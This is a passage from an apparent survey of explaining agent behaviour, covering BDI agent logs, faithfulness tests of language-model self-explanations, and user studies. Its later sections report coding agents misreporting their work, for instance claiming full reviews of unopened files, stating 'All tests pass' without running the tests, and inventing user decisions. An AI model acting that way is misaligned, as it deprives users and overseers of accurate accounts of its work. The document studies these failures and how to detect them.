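The models' explanations were therefore somewhat informative, but they often left out a factor that mattered more than one they named. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.014 to 0.755. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of its answers that omitted a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one they named fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. Its ranking of the factors did not improve as steadily.

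The omission rates for advisors probably overstate the problem. A client profile has 15 uncited fields, and the comparison sets the highest-scoring of those against the lowest-scoring of the three cited fields. Because each score rests on only three reruns, one of the 15 will quite often score higher by chance. Pawar and colleagues also found that the three cited fields had an average necessity score of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. The explanations therefore named factors that mattered but omitted others that were about equally important.

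In the risk task, the models cited jailbreak attempts (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) more often than any other category present in the prompt, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice scored higher on both measures. Someone who monitored these explanations to learn what drives the ratings would be misled.

### Changing something that should not matter

A necessity test changes something that should affect the decision if the explanation is right. Another kind of test changes something that should make no difference and checks whether the explanation changes anyway. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, ran this second kind of test on four models current in late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each tool call,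 they had to describe their state in words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7.

The models also had a tool described as clearing internal buffers and returning the system to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, the reported unpleasantness fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the runs succeeded. In one typical pair of reports, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3.

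Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since models may use a tool when their ratings are highest. As a control, Szeider gave the models a neutral tool for checking the system's status, and the soothing tool lowered ratings by 0.87 points more than this one did. The difference was clear for Claude and Gemini, borderline for Grok and not statistically significant for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with. Pairing the soothing description with a plainer reply produced about the same drop as the full version, so the description caused most of the effect. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and report only on the progress of the task, the drop persisted in Gemini and Grok, while Claude stopped using the tool.

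The models may have only written ratings that fitted the story of a reset, or the description may have changed something in the network that the ratings reflected accurately, as a sugar pill can relieve a patient's pain. In both cases, the rating is a poor guide to how the task is going. The experiment tested reports of a state, so it doesn't show that stated reasons are equally easy to shift, but the same method would work for them. An engineer could give a coding agent a tool called "verify diagnosis" that does nothing, and see whether the agent becomes more certain in its explanation of the fault.

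### Choosing which changes to try

An engineer can't rerun an agent for every word in its context, so someone has to choose which changes to test. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model makes that choice. Given a user's question about the behaviour of one agent among several, such as a car in traffic, the model queries a simulator. It can remove an agent, add one, make one act differently from a certain moment on, or ask what one was doing at a given time. After each simulation it drafts an explanation and chooses the next query, and at the end it combines the results into one answer.

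In the paper's example, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. The language model removes a second car from the simulation, and the first car then stays in its lane. Next, it puts the second car back and makes the first car stay in its lane, which is less safe and less efficient. A third car's behaviour had no influence. The final answer is that the first car changed lanes because the second had cut in and slowed it down.

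Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models writing the explanations. With all five models, explanations from AXIS scored at least 7.7% higher than baseline explanations for perceived correctness. With four of the five, they also led to 23% more accurate predictions of where the car was heading. Another language model judged the explanations, so the tests didn't measure how useful people would find them.

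The cars in these scenarios followed conventional planning algorithms, and the language model was used only to explain their behavior. Applying the method to a language-model agent would require a way to restore its situation and run it again. For a coding agent, an engineer can do this by copying its files and restarting it just before the decision. If the agent's earlier reasoning mentions the factor being tested, the engineer has to remove it there too, or the agent will still read it. For an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email, the simulator would have to predict the suppliers' replies, and the explanation would be only as accurate as those predictions. The final answer, which a language model writes, can also include claims that the simulations don't support, so a user should be able to see the runs behind it.

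### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

In a July 2026 position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests like these do not suit self-explanations, for three reasons. First, language models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Second, they are sensitive to trivial differences in wording, so if an edit removes a comma along with a factor, the missing comma may be what changed the answer. Third, edited inputs are unreliable evidence, because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or may react to the oddness of the edited text.

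Chance variation is the easiest to deal with. Rerunning the agent without changes shows how often its decision varies by chance, as in the coffee example. Pawar and colleagues compare each rerun with a single original decision, so their necessity scores include some of this variation.

Sensitivity to wording requires a different control, an edit that changes the words but keeps the factor. Pawar and colleagues tried this with two models in the risk task, replacing a passage with another that expressed the same kind of risk. For the factor the model had named first, the rating changed in 31% of reruns, compared with 71% when the new passage came from a contrasting category. Some of the 31% may be due to real differences in how serious the passages were, but without such a control, wording could still account for a good part of a necessity score.

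The objection about edited inputs is partly right. No real client has 17 unknown fields out of 18, so the sufficiency scores for advisors describe how the models behave on very strange profiles. But the test still works when a model ignores the input and answers from its training. If the model cites a factor and gives the same answer without it, the low necessity score is correct, and Herrewijnen and colleagues say that such a result can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

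It is also possible to test explanations without editing anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took pairs of similar cases from existing datasets, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two recorded features. A model judged the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

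`gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models tested, on 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such knowledge when they asked models how often they behave in certain ways, but a model explaining a particular answer has the case in its context.

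Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the positions of the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues show that self-explanations can be tested on natural cases and that most carry some information about the decisions they explain. But an explanation, like an ascribed belief, can predict decisions by naming a factor that only correlates with their cause. Necessity tests can distinguish that factor from the cause, because they change one and leave the other alone. The two kinds of test work best together, and neither has yet been used much on agents doing long tasks.

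Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge self-explanations by whether they help people decide and act well. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

Even a well-controlled rerun shows only what the decision depends on. The coding agent's test files, for example, contained a comment naming the function it edited. If the agent edits a different function once the comment is removed, the original edit depended on the comment. But the agent may have read the comment as evidence about the fault, or the comment may have made the function's name more likely to appear in the next command, and the necessity score would be the same either way. If the agent makes the same edit without the comment, it may have ignored the comment the first time, or it may have used the comment then and relied on the failing tests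 in the rerun. With the BDI coffee agent, an engineer can also point to the step at which the interpreter checked `haveMoney`, whereas rerunning the language-model agent shows only whether the decision changed.

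## Execution records and agents' reports of their own work

An engineer can point to the step at which a BDI interpreter checked `haveMoney` only if the software logged that step. Much of the practical work on explaining BDI agents is therefore deciding what to log and how to turn the log into sentences. The software around a language-model agent also keeps a log, and the agent writes its own report, which researchers can check against the log.

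### One log for several readers

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a single log of an agent written in Jason into separate accounts for programmers and designers. The example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner but may serve only ten a day. When the owner asks for an eleventh, the robot sends an apology instead.

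The programmer's account of this refusal runs to a dozen lines. It includes the number of each reasoning cycle, the full text of the plan the robot considered and the function that assembled the message. The designer's account needs about four:

```
1. The owner's request gives the robot the goal has(owner, beer).
2. The robot has no usable plan for the goal and drops it.
3. It forms an intention to handle the failure, using too_much_beer.
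4. It tells the owner too_much(beer).
```

To build a level, someone has to define its types of event, the patterns of lower-level events that produce them, and the links by which one event explains another. For example, "plan selected" and "intention created" in the programmer's account combine into "new intention" in the designer's. The designer can then ask why the robot sent the message and get the intention behind it, then ask why it had that intention and get the goal. Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree, so if one event explains another in the designer's account, the underlying log events must be linked in the same way.

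The explanations are simpler than the coffee function's. For the programmer, the tool explains an event by the goal it served and leaves out the beliefs, which the programmer has to find in the surrounding account. In one test, the researchers removed the line of code that records, after a delivery, that there is beer in the fridge. The robot ordered more beer, and the ordinary console output showed two deliveries without a reason. The programmer's account showed that the robot had chosen the plan for when no beer is available, which pointed to the missing update. The tool cannot answer "why not?" questions. It can report that an action failed, but not what in the environment made it fail.

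Yan and colleagues also describe a third level, for the owner, on which the robot would explain that it refused because of the daily limit, but they did not build it. They could write the designer's rules once because every BDI agent has the same vocabulary of goals, intentions and actions. Requests, limits and refusals are specific to this robot, and a delivery robot would need different rules. For each application, someone who knows it would have to list the events that matter to an owner, decide which of them explain which, and specify the pattern of goals and plans that amounts to each. For example, dropping the beer goal and then using `too_much_beer` might count as a refusal because of the limit.

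### Building the record into the agent

A log can only support explanations of what it contains. In Harbers's early agents, the programmer had to write a logging statement for each decision that might need explaining. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, propose a template called TriQPAN, which makes logging part of every decision. Its name comes from five steps:

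1. **Trigger.** An event starts the decision, such as the agent gaining a goal.
2. **Query.** The agent reads the beliefs and options that it needs.
3. **Process.** It uses them to choose what to do.
4. **Action.** It adopts a plan, updates a belief or acts on its surroundings.
5. **Notify.** It announces what has changed and publishes an event that lists the trigger, the query results, the criterion and the actions.

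A database stores these events. Rodriguez and colleagues built the template into the part of the agent language SARL that manages goals and plans, so a programmer who uses those features gets the record with little or no extra work.

They tested it on the coffee errand. Their agent rates each plan by multiplying its quality and cost scores by 1 if the plan is available and 0 if it is not.

```
kitchen:  0.3 × 1 × 1  =  0.3
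office:   0.5 × 1 × 0  =  0     (Ann is out)
```

The agent goes to the kitchen. Because the record contains each score, an engineer can see that the office would have scored 0.5 and been chosen if Ann had been in. This avoids a weakness of the coffee function, which infers a preference whenever the agent passes over an open branch. Here the preference is a stored number that the program used to choose. The sentence the system generates from the record is less helpful, since it only lists the plans with ratings of 30%, 0% and 0%.

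With a database of events, users can also ask about patterns over time, such as which places the agent visited or how often it gets coffee within ten minutes of starting work. Queries can also keep running while the agent is running. In a search-and-rescue example, one such query produced a live list of a drone's destinations with the reason for each, including a return to base when the battery was low.

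A TriQPAN decision is allowed to depend only on its trigger and its query results, so an engineer can rerun it on the recorded inputs and check that it produces the same action. This check does not cover the wording of the criterion, which the programmer types by hand. In the published code, one line records the criterion as "highest applicability" and the next picks the plan with the highest rating. If someone later changes how the program picks a plan without updating the description, the explanation will be wrong.

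### What a language-model agent's record contains

The record of a language-model agent can be very detailed. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a collection of logs from coding agents that developers used on GitHub. Each log contains the developer's request, any reasoning the agent wrote, each tool call with its input and output, and the amount of text processed at each step. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposed log format, adds fields for the agent's version and for the session that started the current one. That link is useful because an agent often hands work to subagents and gets back only their summaries. Without the subagents' own logs, the record contains only what they reported about their work.

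The five TriQPAN steps show what is missing.

| Step | TriQPAN record | Language-model agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that started the decision | The user's message or the latest tool result |
| Query | The beliefs and options that the agent read | The whole context, with nothing to mark the parts that mattered |
| Process | The criterion and the rating of each option | Reasoning text, where the provider makes it available |
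| Action | The chosen plan or action | The tool call and its arguments |
| Notify | The resulting changes | The tool's output |

A language-model agent's log can record the trigger, action and result much as a belief-desire-intention agent's log does. But no entry identifies a belief or goal that selected the tool call, because the software never handled one. The model's reasoning text can suggest candidates, subject to the limits found in experiments on reasoning traces. Rerunning the agent from a saved state is not a reliable check either, because the same context can produce different calls.

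### How much of the work the report mentions

Most users read the agent's report of its work instead of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much these reports leave out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. A language model split the agent's final message into separate claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one logged action, by file name or command where possible and with a language model's help otherwise. On average, 90.6% of actions had no matching claim.

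This figure depends heavily on how they counted. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. If each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. The claim "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as one action mentioned and eleven omitted. Also, few users want a report that lists every file the agent looked at.

The researchers also gave a language model each report alone and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. When they compared these lists with the logs, the average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so thin reports were not a sign that the work had gone badly.

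None of this shows that the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure falsehood by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. They drew no conclusion from the model's judgments because a human coder checked 99 of them and agreed with only 56%. Most of the disagreements were over claims that the model accepted and the coder rejected. The human check did find some false assurances. In one, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text.

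Counting missing actions also gives a trivial omission the same weight as a serious one. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a user needs. It compares how well a reader can answer questions about the state of the task using the report with how well they can using the execution record.

An agent's tidy account of its steps may partly describe what it meant to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the agent's stated plan, its log and its report to sequences of six action types. When the agent had kept to its plan, the report tended to resemble the log more than the plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled that plan. The measure is coarse, because a typical report contained only four claims. The log often could not show why the agent had changed course, because only 11.5% of sessions contained any separate reasoning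 text, and its median length was 40 characters.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Leaving out an action matters more when the user has asked about it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench around such a case in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent is asked to review a folder of files and report how it scoped the review. The five tasks were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, and review three code repositories. The files for each task fitted into every model's context, so lack of room could not explain a gap in the review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

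The researchers measured coverage from the execution record without using a language model. They counted a file as opened if a tool's output included at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each final report with the list of opened files and sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent had told the user. The researchers had also planted defects in the files so they could see what each kind of review missed.

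| Review | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed to have read everything | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| All files opened | – | 32.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the silent gaps misleading, for a combined rate of 80.4%. Counting both is reasonable in a task where the user asked about scope, but the combined rate hides a large difference between models. When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 kept silent about the gap 65.9% of the time and falsely claimed full coverage 9.8% of the time, so a user would need to ask what it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent but made the false claim 59.0% of the time, so a user would need to check its answer.

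The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. But these agents had warned their users. A false claim takes away the user's reason to look in an unopened file, though it does not itself cause the agent to miss a defect there.

In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the work to subagents. The agents were then more likely to open every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

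These rates are not a guide to everyday work. The researchers chose large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The test shows that capable models given ordinary instructions, with no pressure to deceive, will claim to have read files they never opened, but it doesn't measure how often they do so on small tasks.

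### Claiming more than the record supports

A work report shows completion unfaithfulness if it claims more than the execution record supports. Completion unfaithfulness concerns what the agent did or achieved, whereas the faithfulness of an explanation concerns what produced the action. The claim need not be false. If an agent never ran the tests, the record doesn't support "all tests pass", even if they would have passed. Omissions alone don't count, so the false claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench are examples of completion unfaithfulness, but the silent reviews are not.

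Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected claims from SWE-chat that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had accomplished. Smaller groups misreported a result (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or credited work to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%), and a few claims fell into more than one group. These shares describe only errors that users noticed, and users may notice a wrong "Done" more easily than a wrong explanation.

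In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes waiting for someone to accept it into a project. The agent reported "Done", which would be true only if four conditions were met.

| What "Done" implies | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The agent merged the changes | It created the merge |
| The merged code passed its tests | 225 tests passed |
| The agent uploaded the result | It pushed a branch to the project's main repository |
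| The pull request contains the result | The pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed nothing there |

The record supports the first three but not the fourth, the one the user had asked for. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, then found the contributor's copy and pushed the merge there. A report consistent with the record would have named the branch the agent had pushed to and said that the agent had not yet checked the pull request.

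The agent in this case invented nothing, and the passing tests made its report more convincing. Another agent tested a software plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

A BDI log can contain the same gap between a finished step and the desired result. The programmer's account of the beer refusal ends with the removal of the goal `has(owner, beer)` "because the goal is achieved", although the owner has no beer. Jason counts a goal as achieved when the plan handling it finishes, and here that plan was the apology. A programmer can learn to read "achieved" correctly because its meaning in Jason is fixed and documented, whereas "done" has no fixed meaning in a work report.

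#### How common it is

Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat to estimate how often reports are unfaithful when nobody has complained. They checked the reports' claims against the preceding record and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of the reports. This figure includes all four groups of error, from miscounting a list to reporting a deployment that had not happened.

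The research organisation Transluce reached a similar figure by another method in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Claude Opus 5 judged whole sessions for "overselling", which means leading a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's evidence supports. It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Severe cases, in which the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences serious, made up 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions respectively.

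Most of the 34.7% is therefore fairly mild. In a borderline example, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it had written and deployed the code but could not see the page behind the login. In a severe one, a tool for interviewing the user returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent made up specific user decisions and saved them for later agents to follow. The judge also counted claims that the agent later corrected, so the rate does not mean that a third of users were left misinformed.

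The two estimates are not independent, because both come from SWE-chat, whose developers agreed to publish their logs. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. The much lower rate in Transluce's own sessions suggests that the figure depends a good deal on the users, tasks and models, although the study cannot separate their effects. Transluce also found misleading omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge has to search the whole session for something that should be there.

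Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that has a language model check each claim in a report against the record, guided by their list of error types. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Software can therefore do much of the checking, but someone still has to look at the evidence for any claim that an important decision depends on.

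### Questions that the record can and cannot settle

With a complete execution record, an engineer can find out what an agent did without trusting the model. The record shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, in what order, and with what results. It also shows what the agent did not do. If the record contains no test command, the agent did not run the tests, even if the agent reported running them. Reasoning traces don't support negative conclusions of this kind.

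Whether the work succeeded is harder to establish from an execution record, because the record holds only the checks the agent ran and the output it asked for. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection ran a code checker but filtered the output to a single line, showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error, which the retained line could not have ruled out. To settle such a question, someone has to rerun the check and read all of the output.

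An execution record shows what a language-model agent did, but not why. Suppose an agent is asked to review forty files, never opens six of them and reports a full review. An engineer can use the log to identify the six files and show that the report is false. But the agent may have judged the files irrelevant from their names, lost track of them, or treated a list of file names as their contents. It may also have written "full review" because reports that sounded complete scored well in training, an explanation that Smyth and colleagues suggest but did not test. The log would contain the same tool calls in every case. If a BDI agent had skipped the six files, its log could show a plan whose condition had failed or a false belief that it had already read them, and the engineer would know which one to fix.

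## What user studies measured and what they must add

An engineer who doubts an agent's report can check the log, but the person who asked for the work usually reads only the report and acts on it. So BDI researchers have derived explanations and also tested them on people, mostly by asking which explanations people liked, how useful they seemed and how much people trusted the agent.

### Goals or beliefs

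Harbers and colleagues reported three studies on which parts of a goal tree to show trainees. In one, eight navy instructors spent about 20 minutes in a simulation of a fire aboard a ship, then explained twelve of the characters' actions as they would to a trainee. Their 88 explanations were short, with 62 containing a single belief or goal and 26 containing two. When the instructors then chose from ready-made explanations, they mostly chose ones that gave goals.

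People with no firefighting experience chose differently in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, where Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer gave 20 of them a list of actions by the leading firefighter at a house fire, with four possible explanations for each. They chose the belief that had made the action possible 85% of the time when the action was one of several alternatives, and 97% of the time when it was needed only under certain conditions.

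In the third study, Broekens and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations of 11 actions by a simulated cook making pancakes, a task nearly everyone knows. Ten people saw only goals, ten only beliefs, and ten only the cook's next goal or action. Goals scored higher than beliefs for every type of action, but the highest average rating for usefulness was only 3.4 out of 5. When the same people could pick from the whole goal tree, they often picked a goal and a belief together.

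Harbers and colleagues suggest the difference comes from expertise. A goal is usually easy to guess, so a belief tells a novice more. Experts may not notice what a novice cannot guess. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in method. The firefighting novices compared goals and beliefs side by side, whereas each person who rated the cook's explanations saw only one kind.

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared children and adults. A small humanoid robot that supports children with type 1 diabetes explained its actions to 19 children and 19 adults, citing either a goal or a belief. The adults preferred goal-based explanations more often than the children did.

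### The appeal of valuings

None of these studies offered people a valuing as an explanation. Winikoff and colleagues did, in a survey of 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about the three sources of coffee, learned which one the agent had used, and ranked five explanations. There were three groups, and each read about a different choice.

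The two highest-ranked explanations contained a valuing. One combined a general valuing with a relevant belief, as in "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money". The other made a specific comparison between the options, as in "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal with the beliefs that enabled the action, ranked lower. The general valuing without a belief ranked last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where the coffee was in fact the best.

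Winikoff and Sidorenko repeated the comparison with an imaginary phone assistant called SAM. Its owner usually walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys a bus ticket without asking. Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations of the purchase were, then ranked them. Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that participants would prefer it by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Mentioning that one step was needed for a later one cut the odds by more than two-thirds, but only the longest explanation included this information, so participants may have been reacting to its length.

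People most liked explanations that combined valuings with beliefs, ahead of shorter ones that gave only one or the other. The navy instructors had used an average of 1.3 elements when they wrote their own explanations. People apparently like to receive more reasons than they give, so the length of human explanations is a poor guide to how long an agent's should be.

### When people want an explanation

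*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) examined when a robot should explain itself. Its 33 participants saw up to six situations in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is next to the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, because it can't open it with its hands full.

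Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. They also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. Explanations that gave the circumstances that had determined the robot's choice scored 4.4 out of 5, those that gave a long list of its current beliefs scored 3.9, and those that gave its overall goal scored 1.6. Goals probably scored low because the user had assigned the task and already knew its purpose.

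Wang and colleagues turned the result about surprise into a rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list.

### Winikoff's experiment with and without explanations

The surveys on coffee and SAM compared explanations with each other, so they could not show whether any explanation was better than none. In his 2026 experiment, Winikoff added a group that received no explanation. He collected 161 responses through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. He dropped 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

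One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Everyone read six short scenarios, three about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, they rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they completed a longer questionnaire about trust. The two groups that received explanations also rated the quality and level of detail of the explanations, and their own understanding of the system. At the end, all three groups saw both kinds of explanation for every scenario and said which they preferred.

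People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, although they rated the two kinds about equally for quality and level of detail. Neither kind raised trust above that of the group given no explanation. Median trust was higher with no explanation than with a full one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| What the system did | Which explanation people preferred | Confidence that the system acted correctly |
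|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 2. Robot mixed by hand because it had no mixer | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 3. Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 4. Drone with a low battery headed for a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
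| 5. Drone gave supplies to a first responder | No clear preference | No clear difference |
| 6. Drone flew to the depot for supplies | No clear preference | No clear difference |

In scenarios 3 and 4, people preferred the full explanation. Yet the group given full explanations was less sure that the system had acted correctly than the group given none. People's preferences are therefore not a reliable guide to how an explanation affects their judgement.

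The preference for full explanations in those two scenarios probably comes from badly chosen foils. In scenario 4, the contrastive explanation was that the drone flew towards the charging station instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. That is true, but most people would want to know that the battery was low, which only the full explanation included.

The full explanations for scenarios 5 and 6 also seem to contain a mistake. The drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but its explanation refers to a "task to guide the first responder". Software selected the reasons from a goal-plan tree and a person put them into English, so the error could have come from either step. The contrastive explanations left out this confusing reference, which may partly explain why participants trusted the drone more when given those explanations.

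The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests, because Winikoff tested most outcomes separately for each scenario. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the trust advantage of contrastive explanations holds for the pancake robot but not for the drone. The loss of confidence in scenarios 3 and 4 narrowly misses significance. But Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* offers similar evidence from children, concluding that they can follow a robot's suggestions more often when it doesn't explain them.

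### Explanations that were true by design

A loss of confidence is a bad result only if the agent deserved the confidence. Both of Winikoff's systems behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so he could count higher trust as a success. If the drone had been flying away from an injured person for no good reason, an explanation that lowered trust would have been a success. Similarly, a child who ignores a robot's suggestion has made a mistake only if the suggestion was good.

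The researchers also assumed that the explanations were true. They either generated the explanations from the agent's goals and beliefs or, as with SAM, made up the agent and its reasons together. Apart from slips like the one about the drone's task, participants had no false explanations to detect. It was reasonable to ask only whether people found the explanations clear, convincing and useful, because the method of producing them was supposed to guarantee that they were true.

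A language-model agent has no such guarantee. SAM's valuing was that the bus was the quickest way home and that speed mattered most to its owner. Suppose a language-model assistant buys the ticket because an advertisement in its context recommended the bus company, then gives the same explanation as SAM. The explanation would do just as well in the survey. People would find it believable, acceptable and comprehensible, and would rank it above a clumsy but accurate remark about the advertisement. A developer who used such ratings to choose between explanations, or to train a model to write them, would favor the persuasive false explanation over the accurate one.

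A few older studies did set tasks with a right answer. Winikoff cites one on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations were better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss, but they didn't understand the car significantly better. The most useful task of this kind for testing explanations of a language-model agent is predicting what the agent will do next.

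### Whether self-explanations help people predict a model

Researchers set the prediction task in two ways, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. This task is weak because the explanation can reveal the output, as "I wanted the best coffee, so I paid" does. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. This second task is closer to what users need, because they already know what the agent did and want to know what to expect from it.

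#### A test with people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
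| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With the explanations, people were much more confident but hardly more accurate. They got only 14 more predictions right out of 700 in each condition, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy rose for five of the seven types of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell for another, so the results don't support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. No group saw the same question twice without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing it again.

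The volunteers' notes show how explanations affected their predictions. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, which helped a volunteer predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth say that in this second case a convincing detail led the volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

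Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer outputs. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but there was much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Mayne and colleagues use an example from earlier work that shows why. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, users need to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't include.

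#### Tests with other models as predictors

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations remove between 11% and 37% of prediction errors, a more encouraging result than Hong and Roth's. But Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, and the benefit ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Language models are poor substitutes for people on this task. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a strong model's prediction accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker model's by about 31. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

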